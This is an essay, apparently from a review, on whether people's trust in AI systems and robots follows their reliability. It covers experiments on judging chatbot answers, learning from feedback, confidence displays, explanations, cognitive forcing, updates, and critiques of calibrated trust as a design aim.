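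How far a person's trust should fall after a failure depends on how much evidence she had before. Suppose she expects a program to be right 90 per cent of the time, and it gets the first case wrong. If her expectation was based on evidence worth ten earlier cases, nine right and one wrong, she should now expect 9/11, or 82 per cent. If it was little more than a guess, worth one earlier case, she should expect 0.9/2, or 45 per cent. People who have just met a robot may therefore be right to lose a lot of trust after a single failure.

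This does not excuse the people in Dietvorst's experiments who had seen both sets of forecasts. They had to choose between the model and a person, so its mistakes should have counted against it only if the person made fewer or smaller ones. The people who gave up on a bad robot in the maze had better reason to. The robot performed just as badly in the second round, and the researchers had told them that about half of people survived without a robot.

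### Judging a chatbot's answers

Anyone can see that something has gone wrong when a robot stops in a corner, but a chatbot's wrong answer often reads just like a right one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people can tell the two apart. Across their experiments, 301 people in the US each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

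The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities that a model assigned to possible answers. Users did not see these figures. To score both, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

Expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

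Suppose a user is 90 per cent confident in each of 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50 per cent confident in each of another 40, of which 20 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 points and zero, so the error, weighted by each group's share of the answers, is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

With the models' normal explanations, the error was much larger for users than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because users overestimated the models' accuracy. Users were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, a user was more confident in the right one about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time.

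In the second set of experiments, longer explanations also misled users, making them more confident but no better at recognising right answers. But users responded sensibly when a model's answer expressed uncertainty, so they could use relevant information when they had it.

The finding that users overestimated the models' accuracy may reflect the choice of questions. The study selected questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so it included many that were hard for the models. GPT-3.5 got 55 per cent of its set right, and PaLM2 got 50 per cent. Someone who knew how well these models did on ordinary questions might have expected too much here without being overconfident in them generally. But the choice of questions does not explain why users could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

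Most of the participants also lacked expert knowledge. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. An expert would presumably notice more errors.

Even a model's own confidence is an imperfect guide to whether its answers are right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of factual questions and finds that models' confidence usually ranks a right answer above a wrong one 70 to 85 per cent of the time. In one example, a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time could reduce its error rate to 5 per cent only by withholding more than half its correct answers. So users with full access to the model's confidence would still trust some wrong answers and reject some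 right ones.

### Learning from feedback

People who use the same chatbot for months have more chances to learn how good it is than people who read 40 answers. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn this from repeated conversations. In their first experiment, 123 students answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much the students now relied on it.

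When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, their reliance followed the chatbot's record. The reliable chatbot persuaded people 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. In the experiment without feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the one that was always wrong 48 per cent. That experiment did not show that either record made a chatbot more persuasive, so people had apparently not learned which one to trust.

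Lack of feedback led people to trust chatbots too little as well as too much. They usually resisted a chatbot that had been right four times out of four, because they had no way of knowing its record. The conversations gave them little help. Only when participants had been confident in their first answer were the chatbots more persuasive when they argued for the truth. In a later experiment, chatbots that held a conversation were much more persuasive than a short message stating the answer. Flattery was the tactic most strongly correlated with success, but it may not have been the cause.

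In another of the experiments, people received feedback and relied on AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and on human advisers 65 per cent. A record of good advice also increased reliance on the AI more than on the humans. But a good record protects people only while the adviser keeps giving good advice. After a chatbot had been right in four conversations, one participant let it talk them out of a correct answer in the fifth.

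These results do not show how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead people. The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong, told the chatbot to argue as well as it could for the wrong answer, and gave participants only four conversations to learn from. In earlier research on human advisers, some people adjusted to an adviser's quality without feedback, for example when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. Experts might be able to do the same with a chatbot.

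Even experts can lack the feedback they need to judge how much a machine helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced that time by 20 per cent, when it had increased it by 19 per cent.

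Programmers find out fairly quickly whether their code works, which gives them good evidence about whether AI tools can write code. But they never see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they have very little evidence about whether the tools save time.

The size of the slowdown is now out of date, because AI tools have improved a great deal. METR reported in February 2026 that programmers were probably working faster with newer tools, but it considered its estimates unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. If the tools now save time, many programmers who believe so also believed it when it was false. Their belief may have become accurate because the tools improved, without the programmers getting any better at judging them.

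### Experiments and everyday use

METR tested experienced programmers on their own projects, but most of the other experiments tested people with machines they had known for an hour or less. Daily use could make trust more or less accurate. Someone who works with a program every day sees more of its mistakes and has more to lose from them, but she may also get used to it and stop checking. Salem and colleagues mention satellite navigation, which a newspaper blamed for 300,000 car accidents in Britain. This figure is weak evidence of overtrust, because it does not show how many accidents drivers would have had with a map.

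The experiments are most informative about situations like their own, such as a visitor meeting a robot for the first time, or someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject and never learning the right answer. They are less informative about rare failures after long success. Salem and colleagues ask what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake. If the robot gave a reminder every day for those two years without failing, the 3/n rule would provide good evidence that it failed less than about once in 240 days. Its owner would be right to trust it a lot, but the mistake could still harm her.

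## Can design make trust follow reliability?

People's trust follows reliability only imperfectly, so Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that people need help calibrating it. Designers have tried many ways to help. Many of these methods change how much people trust a machine, but getting people to trust it in the right cases is much harder.

### Raising trust, raising trustworthiness and improving calibration

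In an invented example, a program reads 80 of every 100 X-rays correctly, and doctors accept 80 per cent of its correct readings and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Its maker tries three changes separately, with the following results.

| Change | X-rays read correctly | Right readings accepted | Wrong readings accepted | All readings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 in 100 | 80% | 60% | 76% |
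| A warmer voice | 80 in 100 | 82% | 62% | 78% |
| A more accurate program | 90 in 100 | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| A mark beside doubtful readings | 80 in 100 | 90% | 30% | 78% |

The voice made doctors slightly more willing to accept any reading, right or wrong. The more accurate program deserved more trust, but doctors were no better at spotting its mistakes. Only the marks helped them tell right readings from wrong ones. A team that recorded only how often doctors accepted the program's readings would report all three changes as equal successes. To see the difference, the team also needs to know which readings were wrong.

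Designing a machine to apologise can raise people's trust in it without making it any better. Wischnewski and colleagues describe several experiments in which a machine makes a mistake and then apologises, explains itself or promises to do better. In one, by Esterwood and Robert, such messages made the machine seem more benevolent and honest but generally no more able. If people overreact to a single error, an apology might bring their trust back to about the right level. But it could also restore trust in a machine that will keep failing.

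In *CRiDiT* (2026), people who used an AI system for financial and legal tasks said that the structure, clarity and tone of its answers also affected how reliable they seemed, even when the content was correct. One participant preferred bullet lists to ordinary text, though formatting is no evidence of accuracy. Another lost trust because the system misused legal terms. This is a better reason, since a lawyer who misused them would also seem less competent.

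Wischnewski and colleagues classify designs for calibrating trust along four dimensions:

- **Timing:** the design works while people are using the system, or before or after.
- **Relevance:** it draws on facts about reliability, or on irrelevant features such as a human-like appearance.
- **Adaptiveness:** it is the same for everyone, or responds to signs that a particular person is relying too much or too little.
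- **Content:** it concerns how well the system performs, or how it reaches its answers.

A confidence score beside each answer, for example, is shown during use and concerns the system's performance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) classifies designs more simply, into those that give people information, those that make them think harder, and those that train them.

### Showing how sure the machine is

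If a program is right more often when it is more confident, showing people its confidence gives them a reason to follow some answers and question others. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this in 2020 by asking people to predict a stranger's income with help from an AI. Seeing the AI's confidence in each prediction helped people calibrate their trust but did not make their final decisions more accurate.

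That result is understandable, because confidence scores improve decisions only if people can do better than the AI, or get help, in at least some of the cases where it is unsure. Suppose the AI is only 55 per cent sure of a prediction and the person would also be right 55 per cent of the time. She is correct to doubt the AI, but she gains nothing by using her own judgement instead.

Later results were mixed. Wischnewski and colleagues report one study in which showing the probabilities a model gave to different answers did not help people judge the model, and another in which unreliable cues about uncertainty led to overtrust. *Guided By AI* (2024) describes an experiment on forecasting college admissions in which a display of uncertainty helped people use the model appropriately when its uncertainty was low. The display had no significant effect on trust when uncertainty was high, which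 is when people most need a warning.

Visual explanations can help people compare models. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) describes a test in which 100 people saw visual explanations of two models, one of them deliberately more uncertain. People trusted the more certain model more, by about half a standard deviation. Its average score was 2.9, compared with 3.5 for the other, on a scale where lower numbers mean more trust. This doesn't show that they trusted either model the right amount, or that they could spot an individual mistake.

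The most encouraging result comes from changing how chatbots word their explanations. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated chatbots' accuracy, and they also tried rewriting the explanations to match the models' own confidence. According to Steyvers, quoted in UC Irvine (2025), this improved both people's calibration and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The improvement depends on the confidence being informative, because a chatbot that said "I'm not sure" at random would make people more cautious without helping them tell which answers were right.

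Adding more cues does not necessarily improve trust calibration. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cites a 2026 study of visual uncertainty cues by Ojewale, Ryan and colleagues, whose title begins *More is not better* and includes the phrase "the fragility of trust calibration".

Most of these experiments used tasks that mattered little to the participants. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied 51 gig drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps such as Uber and DoorDash. An AI tool recommended when each driver should work and estimated what they would earn. Some versions gave a single figure, and others gave a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of earnings.

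Ranges raised trust, although the researchers had expected them to lower it by making the tool's errors more visible. This may be because a range changes what counts as an error. A driver who earns $500 after the tool predicted $600 may think it has failed, but if it predicted between $450 and $750, the result is within the range. A range also lets drivers check the tool. If the tool is accurate, they should earn less than the lower figure in about one week in ten.

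Another version of the tool gave a range but said what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn. This hedge made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. The wording was arguably more accurate, since the figures came from past data, not knowledge of the driver's future. But trust and willingness to rely on the tool depended on how accurate drivers thought it was, and all four versions framed the same kind of estimate, so the study cannot show whether ranges improve calibration.

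### Explanations

An explanation could help people catch mistakes by showing the reasoning behind an answer, but people may also treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. In 2021 experiments by Bansal and colleagues, which used beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

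Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also tried explaining individual predictions, but this did not affect trust calibration. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people more of a model's workings made them worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

Whether an explanation helps probably depends on how much work it saves. If an AI marks a route through a large maze, you can check it by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall, whereas finding a route yourself might take several minutes. But if an AI explains its reading of an X-ray by highlighting part of the bone, it may save the doctor very little work, because she still has to decide whether that part is broken.

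Evidence on whether explanations help people with difficult tasks appears to conflict. *Guided By AI* cites an experiment in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI during a hard task, while Wischnewski and colleagues cite one by Lai and Tan in which greater difficulty reduced the benefits of explanations. The results may differ because some hard tasks are easy to check and others are not. People also have to think checking is worth the effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* suggests that someone will take more care over an email to their boss than over judging the tone of a tweet.

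### Making people think first

Better information may not help people who accept advice without thinking. Cognitive forcing designs are meant to interrupt quick, intuitive judgement at the moment of decision and get people to reason more carefully (*Engaging with AI*, 2025).

In the best-known test, published in 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make decisions about food with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

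Reducing over-reliance is an improvement only if people do not also reject too much good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both errors. They asked 397 people to answer two difficult law school admission questions and to count the chickpeas in a photograph of one jar and the jellybeans in a photograph of another. People answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good.

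One group saw the advice as usual. A second saw a disclaimer at the end of every piece of advice, telling them to verify it. A third saw the advice with highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw an argument or calculation but had to work out the recommended answer themselves. The table shows what people did on the admission questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

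| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting lowered reliance on wrong advice by 18 percentage points, but it also lowered reliance on right advice by 14, though the second fall could be due to chance. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right. Suppose these percentages apply to 30 cases in which a doctor and a program disagree about a fracture and one of them is right. If the program is right in 20, the doctor makes about 17.6 correct decisions with plain advice and 16.6 with highlighting. If the program is right in only 10, she makes 15.4 with plain advice and 17.6 with highlighting. A design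 that mostly makes people more cautious therefore improves their decisions when the adviser is poor but worsens them when it is good.

The disclaimer did better than the other designs, which is surprising because it was the same on every answer and so couldn't show which answers were wrong. Perhaps it prompted people to check, and they could catch some mistakes by rereading the question. But the evidence is weak. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and if the six tests (three designs on two tasks) were independent, there would be roughly a one in four chance of getting at least one such result by luck. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Bo and colleagues also note that users may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

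None of the designs significantly improved appropriate reliance in the jar task. When the advice left out the last step of the calculation, people moved more than halfway towards the advice 45 per cent of the time, whether or not doing so would have improved their estimate. With plain advice, they did so 80 per cent of the time when it would have improved their estimate and 61 per cent when it would not. Some people may have thought the last step was not worth doing.

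The measure that Bo and colleagues used for appropriate reliance can also improve when people simply become more cautious. It divides the share of correct advice people follow by the share of wrong advice they follow. Under the strictest definition of reliance in the jar task, the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.45 to 1.91, but the difference between the two shares grew only from 15 to 18 percentage points. The ratio rose mainly because people followed less advice of both kinds.

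On the admission questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had chosen correctly, so it did not protect them from mistakes. The study may also understate how much cognitive forcing can help, because everyone, including the group given plain advice, had to answer before seeing any advice. In ordinary use, many people ask a chatbot before thinking about the question at all.

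### Telling people what the machine cannot do

Makers can also describe a system's limits before anyone uses it. Wischnewski and colleagues report a study by Khastgir and colleagues, which found that knowing an automated vehicle's capabilities and limitations increased trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle, and reduced accidents with the less capable one. Higher trust in the less capable vehicle can be appropriate because drivers who know where it will perform poorly can safely trust it more elsewhere, which is what Lee and See mean by specificity.

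Knowing that a system has limits is much more useful when people also know where those limits lie. Ventura and colleagues gave each of their 418 participants one of five introductions before asking them to judge a program's verdicts on skin lesions. One group saw no example verdicts, one saw confident verdicts, one saw unconfident verdicts, and one saw both. The fifth group also saw both, and learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the verdict a lot.

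This warning did not lower trust. The group that received it rated its trust in the verdicts at about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for the group that saw no examples. Admitting the program's faults may have made it seem more trustworthy. But people who saw both examples without the warning did not report significantly less trust than those who were warned, so the examples may explain much of the difference. In any case, knowing that a program is sensitive to blurring does not help people decide which of 15 sharp photographs it has misjudged.

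Ventura and colleagues found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. They still argue that experience mattered more than the introductions, because the set of cases people saw accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, and the introductions accounted for only another 3 per cent.

This argument is flawed because the study measured calibration as the distance between people's trust and the program's actual performance on the cases they saw. If everyone had answered 70 to every question, they would have been perfectly calibrated on a set where the program was right 70 per cent of the time, and off by 20 points on a set where it was right 90 per cent of the time. The sets would then have explained much of the variation in calibration even though nobody had noticed how reliable the program was. In fact, the sets accounted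 for only about 6 per cent of the variation in trust itself, so people's experience probably affected their trust much less than one would infer from the larger figure.

### Better judgement or just more caution?

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted the effects that designs and circumstances had on appropriate reliance. They found 7 positive effects, 5 negative effects and 6 cases with no explicit effect. These categories can overlap, so the counts don't give a success rate of 7 in 18. The negative factors they list include hard tasks, poor first impressions and how people assess themselves, which are mostly circumstances rather than failed designs.

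The methods with positive effects include cognitive forcing and second opinions. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect, and neither did two common kinds of explanation. This fits the idea that people need to engage with advice as well as receive information about it. But few studies measured under-reliance, so cognitive forcing may look better than it is.

Okamura and Yamada built an adaptive system that tried to correct both overreliance and underreliance. It gave people a cue only when their reliance on it seemed not to match its accuracy at that moment. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, these people did better than others who could see the system's performance continuously. Both groups had access to similar information, so the advantage may have come from getting it when they needed it. The method works only if the system can estimate its own accuracy fairly well, since a wrong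 cue would push people towards the wrong decision.

Information that varies with the machine's accuracy from case to case, such as wording that reflects a chatbot's confidence, has the best evidence of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check, but otherwise they may just make it more persuasive. Cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance more dependably, though it improves judgement only if people can recognise a mistake once they stop to think. General warnings seem more likely to raise or lower trust in all answers, despite the disclaimer's one good result. Apologies give people no information about which answers are wrong.

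A design can only pass on information that somebody has. If a program reports the same confidence whether its readings are right or wrong, and a doctor cannot check them herself, no display will show her which ones to reject. The most a designer can do is tell her accurately how often the program is wrong in cases like hers, so that she can decide whether to use it at all.

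## Is calibrated trust the right aim?

Designers who help people tell a program's right answers from its wrong ones assume that somebody knows which answers are right. They usually also assume that the program will keep working the same way and that people should be using it. Critics question these assumptions and doubt that calibration should be the general aim. They don't recommend blind trust, and most think calibration is useful for some problems.

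### The hiker and the shorter path

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol make the broadest criticism of calibrated trust as an aim. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is in fact shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

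The tool was right and the hiker followed it, so most of the usual measures would count this as appropriate reliance. Benk and Sokol think these measures leave out the hard part of the decision. The hiker also had to consider whether a short path mattered more than a sheltered one, and whether to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

A decision is a small-world problem if the options, the possible states of the world and the consequences are all known. In a large-world problem, some of these are unknown and perhaps unknowable. Deciding whether an X-ray shows a fracture is close to a small-world problem, while deciding whether to change careers is a large-world one.

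Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes three assumptions that often fail in large-world problems:

- **There is a known correct answer.** A map shows which path is shorter, but nothing shows in advance which path will keep the hiker from injury.
- **The benchmark is stable.** Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for advice on finding a better-paid job, and the conversation persuades her that she cares more about free time. The chatbot has changed the goals by which she would judge its advice.
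- **The framing is fixed.** A hiker who considers only whether to follow the tool may never think of waiting for the fog to clear.

The first assumption also matters in practice. Jones and colleagues found that people matched their reliance on a chatbot to its record only when they learned the correct answers. If people need this feedback to calibrate their trust, they are unlikely to manage it on questions that have no right answer.

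Calibration can deal with part of the hiker's problem, because trust is always trust to do a particular thing. A hiker would be right to trust the tool to find the shorter path, but researchers could call it overtrust to rely on the tool for a safe path too, since it did not assess safety. If the hiker knew that the tool measured only distance but gave too little thought to the storm, better calibration would not have helped.

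Suppose the left path takes 40 minutes and the right path 60. The chance of a serious fall is 1 in 100 on the left and 1 in 500 on the right, and the hiker would walk an extra 5,000 minutes to avoid such a fall. If the risk of a fall is converted into minutes, the left path averages 40 + 50 = 90 and the right path 60 + 10 = 70. The hiker should go right, even though the tool is correct about the distance. However, a hiker in the fog does not have these figures, and the calculation leaves out the option of turning back. If the hiker knew all the figures and options, the problem would already be a small-world one.

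Benk and Sokol also say that researchers have applied calibration well beyond the industrial settings it came from. This criticism is only partly fair, because Lee and See were not thinking only of simple problems. They wrote that trust guides reliance when complexity and unanticipated situations make it impractical to understand automation completely. But someone choosing a career may not know what a good result looks like, whereas the operator of a paper mill usually does.

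### When can a study say that people decided badly?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, also think researchers neglect how decisions are framed, but propose a different remedy. They say researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if the study gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best decision. Participants need to know their options, what might be true, how the researchers will score their decisions, and how the AI's advice relates to the truth.

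The best decision depends on the information people had at the time, not on how things turned out. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has not made a mistake, even if the day stays dry. Likewise, the hiker's injury does not prove that the hiker chose badly.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, participants in a study learn that a program predicts flight delays correctly 80 per cent of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. If the program is equally accurate for delayed and punctual flights, 80 per cent of its predicted delays will be right when half of all flights are delayed, but only 31 per cent when one flight in ten is delayed. A participant who ignores a predicted delay may have assumed that delays are rare, so the researchers cannot fairly accuse her of under-reliance.

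Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out what a good decision was in at least one condition, and 25 judged decisions by a different rule from the one used to pay participants. This is a serious problem for research on calibration because many published claims of over-reliance may rest on studies whose participants could not have known what good reliance was.

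It is also a problem for Benk and Sokol. Nobody can say that a different kind of tool would have led the hiker to a better decision without knowing what a good decision would have been.

Benk and Sokol reply that the framework of Guo and colleagues, which compares people with a rational decision-maker, works only when somebody has already defined the decision problem. They welcome Hullman's finding that many studies fail to specify the problem. But they object to her view that research on open-ended decisions is better called descriptive, because this would rule out judging the quality of the decisions they find most interesting.

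This slightly overstates the disagreement. Hullman and colleagues would accept another standard of good decisions if researchers justified it as rigorously as decision theorists have justified theirs. Benk and Sokol mention a possible standard that judges a decision by how well its structure represents the person's goals and whether the person chose a suitable strategy. They admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after the injury. But people sometimes say that a surgeon made the right decision even though the patient died.

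To make this standard rigorous, researchers would have to write it down before a study and show that independent judges agree when they apply it. They could then give one group a tool that recommends an option and shows its reliability, and another group a tool that helps them list their goals and alternatives. If judges who didn't know which tool each person had used consistently rated the second group's decisions higher, that would be good evidence for Benk and Sokol's approach. If the judges could not agree, it would be safer to call such studies descriptive.

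Many large-world decisions contain small-world questions. The hiker still needs to know how long each path is and whether the storm forecast is reliable. Benk and Sokol object only to calibration as a general-purpose approach, so they do not deny this.

### Machines that adjust to people

Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, object to calibration for a different reason. This is the same John Lee who, with See, helped make calibration influential. They write that the aim is "not to maximize trust, or to even calibrate trust", but to support a continuing process of trusting. They think research on calibration neglects how people influence machines, as well as outcomes such as cooperation and resilience.

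Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, propose that designers aim for responsivity, which they define as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. For example, a responsive care robot might notice that its owner spends his mornings in the garden, and remind him about his pills there instead of in the kitchen. A fast response is not necessarily a responsive one, because it can interrupt someone at a bad moment.

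Their paper gives five working criteria. The first is ability, which means that a machine must have what it needs to do its job and must promptly alert the person if it does not. The other four concern anticipating what the person needs, dividing up the work, understanding the context and putting shared goals first. A machine that reports its limits at the right moment helps people calibrate their trust, so responsivity looks more like an extension of calibration than a replacement. But the 2023 article goes further and suggests that responsivity may matter more than reliability for advancing system design.

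Responsivity cannot replace calibration entirely, because people can misjudge how responsive a machine is. A chatbot that remembers a user's name and asks about her holiday may seem attentive while missing what she needs. *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* (Lee, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a questionnaire in which people rate, for instance, how well a machine detects information they have missed. In a survey, people gave a machine higher scores when it did a task that suited it. That is encouraging, but to find out whether someone rates a machine too highly, researchers would have to check how often it detects what people miss. They would then be measuring calibration again, with responsivity in place of reliability.

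The criterion about shared goals raises another difficulty. The US Department of Defense supported the project, and the paper gives a commander's goals as an example of shared goals that a machine should put before the goals of the person working with it. That person would need to know whose goals the machine would put first when they conflict before deciding how far to trust it. Mehrotra and colleagues are sympathetic to responsivity but say that designers must also study human values, social norms and conflicts.

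There is little evidence yet on whether responsivity improves results. Jessica Lee and her colleagues designed an experiment in which 110 people search hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat with help from a more or a less responsive language model. Their 2025 slides report only pilot results. Participants gave the more responsive version higher scores, but some seem to have copied and pasted their responses, and the slides still list the link between responsivity and performance as an open question.

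To show that responsivity matters more than reliability, researchers would need to vary both, preferably over weeks in which the machine sometimes fails and people's goals change. If the more responsive machine led to better work even when it was no more reliable and people's trust was no better calibrated, Chiou and Lee would be right that calibration leaves out something important. If it helped only by improving calibration, responsivity would be a means to the older aim of calibrated trust.

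### When an update changes the machine

People calibrate their trust partly through experience, and an update can make that experience out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose program predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients. If she expects the new version to perform like the old one, she trusts it slightly too little overall and too much for elderly patients.

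Bansal and colleagues studied this problem with a game. Online workers decided whether boxes were defective with help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. They gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also get the correct answer another way, which earned them nothing. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update made the AI 85 per cent accurate. The update helped workers if it introduced no new errors. Otherwise, they did worse than they would have with the old AI, because they had to relearn when to accept its answers.

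The payments show how this can happen. A worker who knows exactly which boxes the old AI gets wrong accepts only its 80 correct answers and earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents per 100 boxes. Suppose the new AI gets all the boxes the old one missed right but 15 others wrong. If she goes on accepting the AI's answers on the same 80 boxes, 65 will be right and 15 wrong, and she will earn only 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, even though the AI's accuracy has risen by 5 percentage points.

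Developers can measure how disruptive an update is by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Bansal and colleagues simulated updates to programs that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. The new programs performed better overall but kept only 40 to 76 per cent of the old correct answers. Training a program to avoid new errors raised this share, at first with little loss of performance.

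Users may not notice a bad update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept their trust even when an update made a system worse. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) calls calibration "the right broad question" but distinguishes several ways it can fail. Feedback may not change a person's beliefs about a system, may change them too little, or may change them without affecting what the person does. A doctor who never heard that an update introduced new errors into a program needs different help from one who knows about the errors but keeps accepting the program's answers out of habit.

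*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses users who cannot tell why an updated system answers the same case differently than before. Telling them about every change would overwhelm them, but if they were told nothing, they would be relying on a system they no longer understand. Developers also cannot stop updating, because systems get worse as the world changes.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system only if the change was not foreseen in the original assessment and affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Smaller changes can still affect when people should rely on the system, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for telling users about changes that matter to them. For instance, the doctor should hear about new errors on elderly patients, but probably not about a faster server.

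Somebody has to find those errors first. If the program gets a new version after every 20 patients, no version will be in use long enough for its record to show that it is reliable. The doctor can use the old version's record if she knows the new version behaves similarly, but she depends on the developer to tell her that.

None of this shows that calibration is the wrong aim, since Lee and See's idea of temporal specificity already requires trust to change when a system does. But calibration may be impractical for systems that change faster than anyone can test them. Researchers could test this by giving people an update that makes the system better or worse, with or without a notice explaining what changed, and measuring how soon their reliance moves in the right direction. The notice would have to be specific. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites evidence that merely telling users a model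 has been updated can help restore trust after failures, and such a message could do this even if the update fixed nothing.

### Should anyone use it at all?

Suppose an AI system teaches and grades as well as human teachers do, and parents and students trust it exactly as much as they should. Everett and colleagues point out that this would not mean schools should use it instead of teachers. They cite scholars who fear that algorithms will give people fewer opportunities to take part in decisions, or that a technologically advanced society will lose its moral skills.

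Well-calibrated trust can also serve bad ends. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people were more likely to cheat in a die-rolling game when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. Someone who uses an algorithm to cheat may accurately judge how well it will cheat. A driver who knows exactly how often her car will fail to stop for a stationary vehicle, and looks at the map anyway, also has calibrated trust, but she is endangering other people.

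The best reply is that calibration helps people decide whether they can rely on a system for a task, but that is only part of deciding whether to deploy it. A school or hospital must also consider whether the task is a good one, who will be harmed by mistakes, and whether those people have had a say. Everett and colleagues would probably agree, since they recommend calibrated trust and then ask whether even that is desirable. Reliability still matters morally, because a weapon that often mistakes civilians for soldiers is unacceptable for that reason alone. But even if a weapon never made that mistake, people would still have to decide whether a machine should make the decision to kill.

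Loss of skill is a harder problem, because it can make people worse at using a system they trust correctly. Suppose a program reads 80 of every 100 X-rays correctly, and a doctor catches 10 of its 20 mistakes without rejecting any correct readings, so that together they get 90 right. If years of relying on the program leave her able to catch only two of the 20, they will get 82 right. She may have known all along that the program is right 80 per cent of the time, in which case a study of her trust would find nothing wrong.

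People may also feel less responsible for what they do with a machine's help. Everett and colleagues cite a simulated drone-strike task in which participants felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. People could feel less responsible even if they judged the AI's accuracy perfectly.

Researchers can test whether skills decline by having doctors read X-rays without the program before their hospital adopts it and again a year later. They can then compare the results with those of doctors at a hospital that did not adopt it. If the doctors' skills fell, the hospital could schedule regular practice without the program, or decide that the benefits outweighed the loss.

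Even if children would get equally good results without human teachers, whether they should have them is partly a question of values. Studies of what else children gain from teachers could narrow the disagreement, but parents, teachers and voters would still have to decide. A survey showing that parents trust an AI's grades would not settle the question, because a parent can believe every grade is fair and still want a teacher to read her child's essay.
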